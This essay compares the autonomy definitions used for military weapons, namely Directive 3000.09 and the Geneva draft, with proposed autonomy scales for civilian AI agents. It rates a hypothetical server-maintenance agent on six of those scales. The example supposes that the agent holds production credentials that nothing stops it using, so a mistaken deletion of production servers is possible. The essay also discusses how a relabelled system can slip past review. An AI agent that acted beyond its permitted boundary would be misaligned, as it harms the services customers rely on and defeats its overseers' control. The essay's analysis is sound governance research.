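# Weapons Autonomy Definitions as a Guide to Classifying Civilian AI Agents

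## What the weapons definitions say and what they are for

An autonomous weapon is, roughly, a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Such weapons predate the current wave of artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters from the early 1990s, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out. Officials and diplomats have argued for more than a decade over which weapons count. The United States published its policy in 2012, and talks under a United Nations convention began in 2014.

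An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in an environment, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. A chatbot can draft an email for its user to send, while an agent with access to the mail account can send the email, read the reply and act on it. Agents differ in how much they do unaided. Some wait for approval before every command, while others work toward a goal for hours and report at the end. Laboratories, researchers and standards bodies are now proposing scales to classify agents, so they have to decide what makes a system autonomous. Weapons officials have already had to answer that question in writing.

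In the weapons definitions, a target is the person or object to be engaged. The word can also describe the file, account, machine or person that a civilian agent's action affects. Most of the choices in the weapons definitions then have a civilian counterpart. For example, someone or something has to pick which account to close, check that it is the right one, and notice in time if it is not.

### What hangs on a class

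A definition of this kind has little effect until a rule refers to it. In the United States, a weapon classed as autonomous generally needs senior officials' approval before its developers can proceed. Congress also requires the Secretary of Defense to report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The primer also reports that about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations want a ban. The definition in a ban could be broad enough to outlaw air defences that armed forces already use, or so narrow that it outlaws no existing weapon.

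Private contracts can depend on the same words. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with coercive measures that Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls unprecedented. Neither side could know what it was giving up without some shared idea of what "fully autonomous" covers.

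Civilian scales could acquire the same kind of force. If a bank let agents below a certain level move money unattended and required a signature for the rest, anyone selling a payment agent would have a reason to want it rated below that level, whatever the agent does.

### The three categories of Directive 3000.09

The American policy is Directive 3000.09 of the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued it in November 2012. Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw its revision, called it "in many ways the world’s first policy statement on autonomous weapon systems" in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The department made a minor change in 2017 and reissued the whole text in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023)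 found that the new version kept the basic structure and substance of the old one and left key terms ambiguous.

The glossary uses three terms to sort weapons, mainly by who selects the target. It does not sort them by how advanced they are, so an old and fairly simple machine can count as autonomous when a much more advanced one does not.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting here means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets to engage.

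A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but an operator who picks only a model of tank has not selected a target in the directive's sense. Within that limit, the weapon may find and track possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot, and steer itself to impact.

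The semi-autonomous class also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on only after launch. For example, an operator fires such a missile toward a ship, and the missile's seeker turns on near the expected position and homes in on what it finds. Nobody confirms the target at that point. The directive relies instead on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that the seeker's field of view, its "acquisition basket", contains only what the operator chose. This is a large allowance, since the same missile fired into crowded water could strike a ship that nobody selected.

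An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is one designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including after a malfunction.

The glossary treats the operator-supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon, although Just Security presents the three definitions as three levels. An operator-supervised weapon also selects and engages targets with no further input; the operator may override it, but it will fire if the operator does nothing. The main distinction is therefore between weapons that pick their own targets and weapons whose targets an operator has picked. Supervision matters later, when the department decides which autonomous weapons can skip the extra review. A single weapon may fit both the autonomous and semi-autonomous definitions, because the first depends on what a weapon can do and the second on what people intend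 it to do.

### The senior review and its exemptions

When a weapon is classed as autonomous, senior officials must review it, in addition to the testing and legal checks that other weapons go through. The classification does not make the weapon unlawful. The Congressional Research Service notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit the development or use of such weapons.

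The review has two rounds. Before formal development, three officials must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the weapon needs a second approval, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. In the first round, the officials check the plans and design to see whether the weapon will keep its engagements within the time and area its commander intends, whether it will stop or ask for input if it cannot, and whether the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. In the second round, they look for demonstrated performance under realistic conditions and proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

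An approval covers the weapon as officials reviewed it. If its developers change the algorithms, missions, operating environments or intended targets so much that it falls outside the earlier approval, the new version must go through both rounds of review again. A similar rule would often apply to AI agents, because their developers frequently replace the underlying model but keep the product's name.

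Four groups of weapons escape the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they engage only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
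- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

The directive excludes several categories, including mines, unguided munitions, unarmed platforms and cyberspace capabilities. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but a law for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to tell Congress of any waiver.

The organisation that wants a weapon largely makes the first decision about which class it belongs to. The military services and other components submit the weapons that need approval, and a working group advises them on doubtful cases when they ask. Before the 2023 reissue, Horowitz confirmed to FedScoop that no component had yet triggered the complete review. Ten years without a full review could mean that nobody in the department had proposed a weapon that needed one, or that developers had designed or described their weapons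 to stay within the exemptions. Outsiders have little way of telling, because Pentagon officials have repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons have gone through the process (DefenseScoop, 2023).

### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion instead describes a human's place in the "loop", the cycle of decisions from finding a target to striking it. A human is in the loop if the system waits for the person's decision, on the loop if the system proceeds by itself while the person watches and can stop it, and out of the loop if it proceeds with no such check. The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to the semi-autonomous, human-supervised and autonomous categories respectively.

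Outsiders supplied the match between the loop phrases and the directive. Before the 2023 reissue, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that "human in the loop" never appears in department policy and that the directive does not require a human in the loop. The 2023 text uses none of the loop phrases. Even so, a Defense Department official told NOTUS in June 2026, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That statement is hard to reconcile with a document that defines weapons needing no operator after activation and sets out how to approve them.

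The directive requires every weapon it covers to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require manual control, so a commander who decides where, when and why to launch a weapon may be exercising enough judgment even if nobody operates it manually afterwards.

The loop phrases also don't specify which decision they refer to. The operator of a fire-and-forget missile is in the loop when choosing the target and out of it seconds later. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each engagement, which is what most people mean by "in the loop". Both descriptions, which Just Security sets side by side, could be accurate, because the first fits what the drone can do and the second fits how its users operate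 it. The same confusion can arise with civilian agents. If a manager approves an agent's plan but sees none of the two hundred commands that follow, the manager is in the loop for the plan but not for the commands.

### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

The 2023 wording may change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum does not prescribe new definitions, and its glossary has no entry for autonomous weapons. It requires the update to be consistent with a general policy of faster adoption, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" alongside commitments to reliable and controllable systems and to the chain of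 command.

Reactions to the pace of the update were divided. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hurried update that weakened safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, and asked how the department would prevent both (Gallego, 2026). Horowitz, who had left government by then, was less worried about the update because he trusted the military to insist on weapons that work reliably. According to Liang, a Senate committee's defense bill would write the existing review into law and specify what human supervision must include, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

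No revised directive appears to have been made public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The department must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, so Congress could learn of a new text before the public does. Meanwhile, work on the forces themselves has continued, and a Pentagon memo of 30 November set dates for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Until a revision is published, the January 2023 definitions are the latest the public can examine.

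### The Geneva talks

The directive binds only the American military. The main international discussions of autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty with five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. States began these discussions in 2014 and have held them through a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) since 2017. Decisions require consensus, so in practice one state can block them.

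The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) keeps a "rolling text", a working draft of what an agreement might contain. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons joined with other technology into a working whole that "can identify, select, and engage a target" while no human operator intervenes in those tasks. The group calls this a characterisation and has agreed on the wording only provisionally. The text leaves room to modify it later or to exclude certain types of system.

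Under two notes attached to the characterisation, a weapon remains in the class even if a human set the parameters of its targets, or if someone can use it without killing anyone. The first note resembles the American rule that choosing a type of target is not choosing a target. Unlike the American definitions, the Geneva text has no separate categories for semi-autonomous or supervised weapons, so a system is either in the class or outside it. Another difference is the verb "identify", which is now disputed and does not appear in the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

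On paper, classifying a system as an autonomous weapon has more consequences under the Geneva draft than under US policy. The draft would prohibit using any such system whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. For all other systems in the class, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a system can undertake by itself. They should also ensure that someone can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself, and that it cannot significantly alter its own mission parameters without human intervention.

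None of this is in force, and bringing it into force has become harder. The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Over the last night, the protocol in the drafts became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, and the reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed. On 21 November the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal force open. The characterisation therefore remains a non-binding working description, and no court or inspector has had to apply it to a weapon.

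### When a definition holds up

Both definitions came out of long bargaining, which does not show that they work. A definition works if independent assessors put the same system in the same class, if relabelling a system does not change its class, and if people can still classify systems that the drafters never saw.

Assessors can find it hard to agree on whether a weapon is autonomous. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against convoys and retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. The two sides disagreed about what had happened as well as about terminology, and no definition can supply missing facts. But such disputes will continue if a definition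 depends on facts that outsiders cannot observe.

The relabelling test is whether someone can put a system in a milder class without changing what it does unaided. If so, the definition can be gamed. Just Security describes weapons that can operate fully autonomously but that militaries field as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", and contractors who use whatever terms win the contract. If engineers alter a drone so that it cannot fire without an operator's consent, however, it does less by itself and its class should change. Likewise, a company changes what its agent does unaided if it removes the agent's access to the payment system, but not if it only renames "autonomous mode" as "assisted mode".

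The company Scale AI promotes new systems for what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents process incoming data, plan actions in several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. Such an agent may influence which targets a commander considers without ever guiding a missile. It is unclear whether the directive's categories cover such an agent and, if they do, which one applies.

A definition could pass all three tests and still draw the line in the wrong place. Suppose a rule classed every weapon over one tonne as autonomous. Assessors would all agree, relabelling a weapon would not change its classification, and any future weapon could be classified within minutes, but the classification would not show who chose the target.

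## The autonomy scales proposed for AI agents

The American directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target. Researchers and companies classify AI agents by other criteria, such as how much the user takes part in the work or how much of the program the AI model controls. Many borrow the form of SAE J3016, the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Their scales therefore look alike, but an agent at level 4 on one would often be at a different level on another.

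Most autonomy scales for AI agents assign each agent a single numbered or named level in an ordered series. Nearly all the scales are proposals from a research group or a company. The main adopted standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines autonomy so strictly that few agents in use, if any, would meet the definition.

### The role left to the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". They name each of their five levels after the role that remains for the user. To illustrate the levels, they imagine an agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level and gets the same request, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

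- L1, operator: the user plans the work and does most of it, while the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on request.
- L2, collaborator: the agent drafts a plan that the user can edit, the two divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- L3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can comment or pause the work but may have no way to take it over.
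- L4, approver: the agent contacts the user only about obstacles it cannot get past alone, such as a missing password or an action that needs sign-off.
- L5, observer: the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, because only the arrangement between user and agent changes from level to level. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can have a lot if the task is simple. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which in their usage grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that runs all day in the background but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An agent's autonomy level alone therefore does not show how much harm it could do.

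Here, "user" means whoever issues the first request, whether a person or another AI agent. An agent could therefore be classified at L4, which has an approver, in a system where no human approves anything.

Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". Assessors first run the agent on a set of test tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate on all of them, it is at L5. Otherwise, a standby user gives the kind of help typical of L4, such as approvals, then the kind typical of L3, and so on until the agent succeeds. The agent's level is determined by the least help it needs to succeed.

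This procedure measures something close to capability, which the definition was meant to keep separate from autonomy. An unreliable agent that runs unattended and never consults anyone is at L5 by design, but it would get a lower level in the test because it fails without help. A rule that required extra checks only at L5 would then miss this agent.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) nonetheless adopts all five of the scale's levels and assigns stricter controls to the higher ones. The framework rates the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves.

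Mirsky's scale, in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), also concerns the division of work between human and agent. It runs from L0 to L5, and an agent reaches L3 when it can decide for itself to hand control back to a human. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies the scale to agents that sent email, managed files and ran shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system). It places them at only L2 because they could not reliably tell when a task was beyond them, and getting stuck and waiting was not enough for L3. An agent that consults its user less generally moves up Feng and colleagues' scale, but it stays near the bottom of Mirsky's if it fails to consult anyone when it should.

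### Control of the program

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, base their scale on the software rather than the user. The scale ranks systems by how much the model controls program flow, the order in which a program carries out its steps. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written. At the third, it picks a function to run and the values to feed into it, and at the fourth, it keeps deciding what to do next and when to finish. At the fifth and highest level, which they call a fully autonomous agent, the model writes and runs new code.

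An assessor with access to the code can settle most of these questions by reading it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score an agent's orchestration code, which connects the model to its tools, on impact and oversight. They tried the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents. The check doesn't require running the agent, so it is inexpensive and cannot do any damage. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a first step but object that it does not capture how user and agent interact.

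The top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale is less clear than the rest. Their table of levels classes any agent whose model creates and executes new code as fully autonomous, but their text defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents routinely write and run code, so the table puts them in the class that Mitchell and colleagues want nobody to develop. Under the text's definition, a coding agent could fall outside that class if its developers kept it in a sandbox, a closed environment with no route to outside systems. Other researchers also disagree with the table's classification. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria from September, fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

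### Autonomy as one dimension among several

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the driving levels to AI agents in general, but make autonomy only one of four dimensions. Their autonomy levels, A.0 to A.5, depend on how much an agent does without its principal, the person or system it works for. At A.2, the agent handles a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control. At A.3, it does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. An A.4 agent does everything by itself in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in all others. An A.5 agent needs no oversight in any circumstances, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider undesirable unless developers have contained the system's effects, limited its capabilities and aligned it robustly.

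The other dimensions are goal complexity, generality and efficacy (an agent's power to change its environment). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate efficacy from E.0 to E.5, based on how much the agent can change and what kind of environment it acts in. An agent with constrained impact in a physical environment scores E.3, as does one with intermediate impact in a "mediated" environment, where a human must carry out the agent's recommendations. An agent that can only observe scores E.0 in every environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer these values as rough guidance and expect the weightings to need adjusting for particular uses.

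The list of environments has a gap. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries and people can often reset it, a mediated one affects the world only through humans, and a physical one contains tangible objects. An agent that trades shares by itself fits none of these, because the money is real and no human mediates its trades. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves use such an agent to explain why efficacy matters. Many other agents that act through software would be just as hard to place.

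The four ratings are kept separate and together make up an autonomy profile. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drew up profiles for the Go-playing program AlphaGo, a Waymo driverless car, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. They stress that one model can have very different profiles in different products, since its efficacy depends on the tools and environment that developers give it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) contains a simpler system of two scales, one for what an agent can do and one for how much autonomy its organisation allows it. The organisation considers the first rating when it sets the second, but can choose a lower one.

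Some autonomy scales are designed for a single field. In *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025), an L3 agent takes charge of data work while humans supervise. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) uses a three-level scale for medical agents. A clinician still reviews the output at Level 2, and no current system fully reaches Level 3. *ASTELD* (2026) uses another five-level scale and rates OpenClaw, an agent that can carry out complex goals from start to finish, at up to L4. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, written for software engineers, Osmani (2026) assigns levels to tasks rather than agents and asks what verification would justify a given level. "Level 3" is therefore hard to interpret unless the speaker names the scale.

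### What the laboratories have used

Google DeepMind proposed an early autonomy scale in 2023. *Levels of AGI* mainly grades progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad competence across many kinds of task, but it also defines six levels of autonomy: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels, but designers and users may still choose a lower one. For example, an examiner testing a new driver would want a car with no automation even if self-driving cars were widespread.

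DeepMind's labels are easy to confuse with later ones. Its Level 2 "consultant" is the AI, while the L3 "consultant" in Feng and colleagues' scale is the user. DeepMind also reserved the word "agent" for fully autonomous AI, and its only example was an autonomous personal assistant, marked as not yet unlocked. Companies now use the word for systems at many levels.

OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defines no levels. It describes "agenticness" as a matter of degree, with no clear line between agents and other AI systems such as GPT-4. Agenticness has four components: the complexity of the goal, the complexity of the environment, adaptability to unexpected circumstances, and independent execution. Only independent execution comes close to what Feng and colleagues mean by autonomy. A chess program that learned to play every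 other board game expertly would become more agentic, because it could succeed in more environments, even if people supervised it as before. Both the DeepMind and OpenAI papers predate the wave of agent products that Mitchell and colleagues trace to late 2024.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studies agents in use and does not propose a ladder of autonomy levels. It treats autonomy as "an emergent characteristic of a deployment", which depends on the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user supervises it. The company's researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running one command) and had its Claude model rate each from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. Automatic cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for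 risk, though the researchers could not tell whether the trades took place.

The same study includes figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which suggest that one product may not have a single level of autonomy. Fairly new users let it run without approving any actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. However, experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for beginners. A scale based on approvals alone would count the drop in approvals as a rise in autonomy but would not reflect the more frequent interruptions.

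The length of a turn at the 99.9th percentile also rose, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic's researchers doubt that better models were the only cause. Users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product may have contributed. If the researchers are right, a level assigned at release could be out of date within months, even if the model hasn't changed.

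Anthropic's scores would be hard to write into a rule. Claude assigned them by judgment, without fixed criteria for each number, and Anthropic treats them as a way to compare actions, not as precise measurements. A second assessor would have trouble showing that a tool call deserved a 6 rather than a 7. Anthropic also sees only part of its customers' systems, so an agent that appears to act alone may have a human reviewing its work later.

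### Standards, guidance and drafts

ISO/IEC 22989 is an AI vocabulary published by two international standards bodies (ISO/IEC, 2022) and adopted as a European standard in June 2023 (CEN, *Information technology*, 2023). Under this standard, a system is autonomous if it is capable of "modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight, as quoted in *autonomous systems*, a page from the German research institute bidt. An agent that works unattended for a week toward a goal its user set is not autonomous by this definition. Neither would the Harpy drone be, since it finds radar transmitters on its own but cannot switch to another kind of target.

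Several of the proposals include autonomy in this strict sense, but at the far end of a scale. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) has three levels, and an AI can develop its own objectives only at the third. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the ability to generate goals at the top of goal complexity, a separate dimension from autonomy. An agent that is not autonomous under ISO/IEC 22989 may therefore rank high on another scale.

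Standards bodies disagree on what autonomy means. A draft vocabulary for the aviation industry from the British Standards Institution (BSI, 2024) defines it as a characteristic "represented by a scale" of human oversight and control. By this definition, a system can have some autonomy even if it cannot change its goals.

A third definition, in European machinery law, describes "autonomous mobile machinery" as having a mode in which all its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement. As bidt points out, a machine would then stop being autonomous as soon as one of those functions failed, when it would be more natural to say that it had stopped being safe. Because the definition includes safety, it cannot be used to identify unsafe autonomous machines.

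The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has a proposal closer to daily practice in companies. In January its chief executive sketched six levels, based on what a human must authorise, in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026). At Level 0 the AI only informs. At Level 1 a human approves every action, and at Level 2 a human approves a whole plan, which the AI then carries out. At Level 3 the AI acts within boundaries set by a human and refers anything beyond them to a person. It may, for example, work on development systems but not production ones, or approve expenses up to $1,000. At Level 4 humans watch for anomalies and step in. A Level 5 system can set its own goals, and Reavis thinks no company should deploy one today.

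Claude Code belongs at Level 1 under its default settings, which require the user to approve each action. But it counts as a fully autonomous agent in Mitchell and colleagues' table because it writes and runs code.

Reavis insists that boundaries need technical enforcement, and calls a policy that limits an AI to development systems "meaningless" if the AI can reach production and nothing prevents it from acting there. The proposal also ties each level to a rank of approver, from a business owner at Level 1 to executives at Level 4, much as the Pentagon sends autonomous weapons to senior officials for approval. Reavis presents the proposal as an invitation to a conversation. Open questions include whether a single system should have a single level and how an auditor would check the level a company claims.

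Governments have begun work on agents too. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It lists an agent's autonomy as one of several risk factors, alongside others such as access to sensitive data and whether people can reverse the agent's actions. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, a programme for developing standards that focuses on security, identity and the ability of agents to work together.

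### One maintenance agent on six scales

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its servers, and an engineer tells it to "remove unused test servers". The agent has credentials (passwords and keys) for both the test servers, where developers try out software, and the production servers, which run the services customers depend on. It lists the servers and uses their names and recent activity to decide which are unused test servers. It then writes a short script to delete them and runs it.

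The agent's instructions limit it to test servers, but nothing in the system would block a command to delete a production server. The agent contacts the engineer only if a command fails or a password is missing. The engineer can follow the log, send the agent a message or stop it. Nobody has tested whether the agent can recognize when a task is beyond its abilities.

| Scale | Question | Result | Reason |
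|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | What role does the user have? | L4 of L1 to L5 (approver) | The engineer gets involved only when the agent is stuck |
| Mitchell and colleagues | How much of the program does the model control? | Highest of five levels (fully autonomous) | The model writes and runs its own script |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy only | How much does the agent do without its principal? | A.4 of A.0 to A.5 (high autonomy) | It does the whole job alone unless something goes wrong |
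| Reavis | What does a human have to authorise? | Level 3 on paper, closer to Level 4 in practice | The boundary is a written instruction with no enforcement |
| Mirsky, in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* | Can the agent decide when to hand back control? | L2 of L0 to L5 | It stops when a command fails, with no sign that it can recognise its own limits |
| ISO/IEC | Can the system change its own goal or domain of use? | Not autonomous | The engineer and the company set both |

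The assessors here have the same facts, unlike the two sides in the Kargu-2 dispute, but their answers range from "not autonomous" to "fully autonomous". Most of these answers are compatible because the scales measure different things.

A few of the ratings are open to argument. An agent at A.3 relies on its principal for critical decisions. The critical decision in this job is which servers to delete, and the agent makes it itself, which points to A.4. But an assessor who considered all the company's server maintenance, rather than this job alone, might find that the engineer makes most of the critical decisions and choose A.3. Under ISO/IEC 22989, someone could object that an agent with production credentials can already leave its domain of use. But deleting a production server by mistake probably breaches the intended domain without changing it.

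Small changes to the agent show more clearly what each scale measures. Suppose the company adds an approval gate, so that the agent must wait for the engineer's approval before every deletion. On Reavis's scale, the deletions drop to Level 1. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent can stay at L4, because the approver's role already includes signing off on consequential actions. The agent also stays at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' table, because the model still writes the script and the program still runs it once the engineer agrees.

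Next, suppose the developers replace the agent's ability to write scripts with a ready-made delete function. The agent falls one level in Mitchell and colleagues' table, from fully autonomous agent to multi-step agent. It can still choose and delete the same servers without asking anyone, so a developer who wanted a milder label could easily get one this way. The other five results stay the same.

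Finally, suppose the company takes away the agent's production credentials. This matters more to customers than either of the other changes, because a mistake can now destroy only test servers. The agent now has a real boundary in Reavis's sense, which places it clearly at Level 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could record the change under efficacy, which they rate separately from autonomy, if they could decide which of their three environments a server belongs to. The other autonomy ratings don't change, even though the agent can no longer take down the company's live services.

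## Whether autonomy means what a system can do, is meant to do, or does

The maintenance agent could delete a production server because it has the passwords. Its instructions prohibit this, and in the example it deletes only test servers. Whether it counts as autonomous over production servers depends on which of four things "autonomous" describes.

- Capability is what a system could do unaided if people let it. The agent could delete any server its credentials reach.
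- Declared intent is what the maker or owner says the system is for. The company says that this agent is for clearing out test servers.
- Permission is what people and controls let the system do unaided in a particular deployment. It may rest on a written rule, which the system can break, or on a technical control that blocks the action. This company has only the rule.
- Observed behaviour is what records show the system did unaided. The agent's log would list deleted test servers and nothing else.

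An official who looked only at declared intent would put this agent in a mild class, even though its capability would put it in a strict one. The four senses of autonomy usually coincide for simple machines, but they diverge when software can do more than its owner wants it to, as with many drones, cars and agents.

### "Can" and "is intended to" in the directive

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon by capability (what it "can" do) and a semi-autonomous one by declared intent (what it "is intended to" do). The 2012 definitions, which CSIS quotes, used the same wording. A drone that can choose its own targets therefore meets both definitions if its army intends to use it only on targets an operator picks.

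Commentary on the directive tends to blur the difference between what a weapon can do and what it is authorised to do. Just Security counts a weapon as fully autonomous if it is "able and authorized" to select and engage targets by itself. The directive's definition does not mention authorisation. If it required authorisation, a commander could take a weapon out of the autonomous class by issuing an order. Under the actual wording, the weapon would stay in that class because the order changes how people use it, not what it can do.

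Under the review rule, weapons with "both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation" need senior approval unless their intended use falls under an exemption. According to CSIS, the Harpy has an autonomous mode in which it circles for up to nine hours and attacks emitters that match its library of enemy radars. If the American military wanted to buy it, adding a second mode in which an operator chose which radar to attack would not remove the need for approval.

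Intent matters again in the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, which covers those without any mode "in which they are intended to function" autonomously. Suppose a drone's software can choose and attack a vehicle, and a switch on the control screen turns this function on. The drone has both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode, so it needs the review. The developer could then remove the switch, leave the code in place and describe the drone as semi-autonomous. People could argue about whether the drone still "can" select targets, but nobody intends any remaining mode for that purpose, so the exemption appears to apply.

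Other parts of the directive make this harder to exploit. The department must document the finding that a weapon's intended use is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. Testers must also check later software versions for "any new operating states", so evidence of what the weapon does has some role after fielding. The process is weakest at the start, when the organisation that wants the weapon decides whether to submit it for review.

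### Four drones

Public evidence about real weapons rarely covers all four senses. Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm, and Just Security concludes that the Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself. In the field, however, an operator reportedly has to approve each engagement. Just Security attributes this restriction to both the system's design and operating procedure. If the software cannot attack without an operator's consent, the drone as delivered lacks the capability that defines an autonomous weapon under the directive. If only a procedure requires that consent, the drone has the capability and may need the directive's senior review. Much of the public evidence about both what the drone can do and how its users restrict it comes from Anduril.

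The two sides in the dispute over the Kargu-2 drone in Libya rely on different senses of autonomy. STM, the manufacturer, describes how people are meant to use the drone, while the analysts who called it fully autonomous relied on reports of what it did there. STM's description could be accurate even if someone in Libya used the drone differently. No public record from the drone shows who or what picked a target.

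The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, is a loitering munition, a drone that searches an area and then crashes into its target. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous. Its sensors and software let it operate where jamming blocks radio control, and it can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. If that is right, the V2U meets the American definition regardless of what Russia intends it to do. The evidence that it was deployed is stronger than the evidence that it selects targets, which comes mainly from one side in the war. Engineers could study a captured V2U to learn what its software can do, but they might not be able to tell whether the crew had chosen the target before launch.

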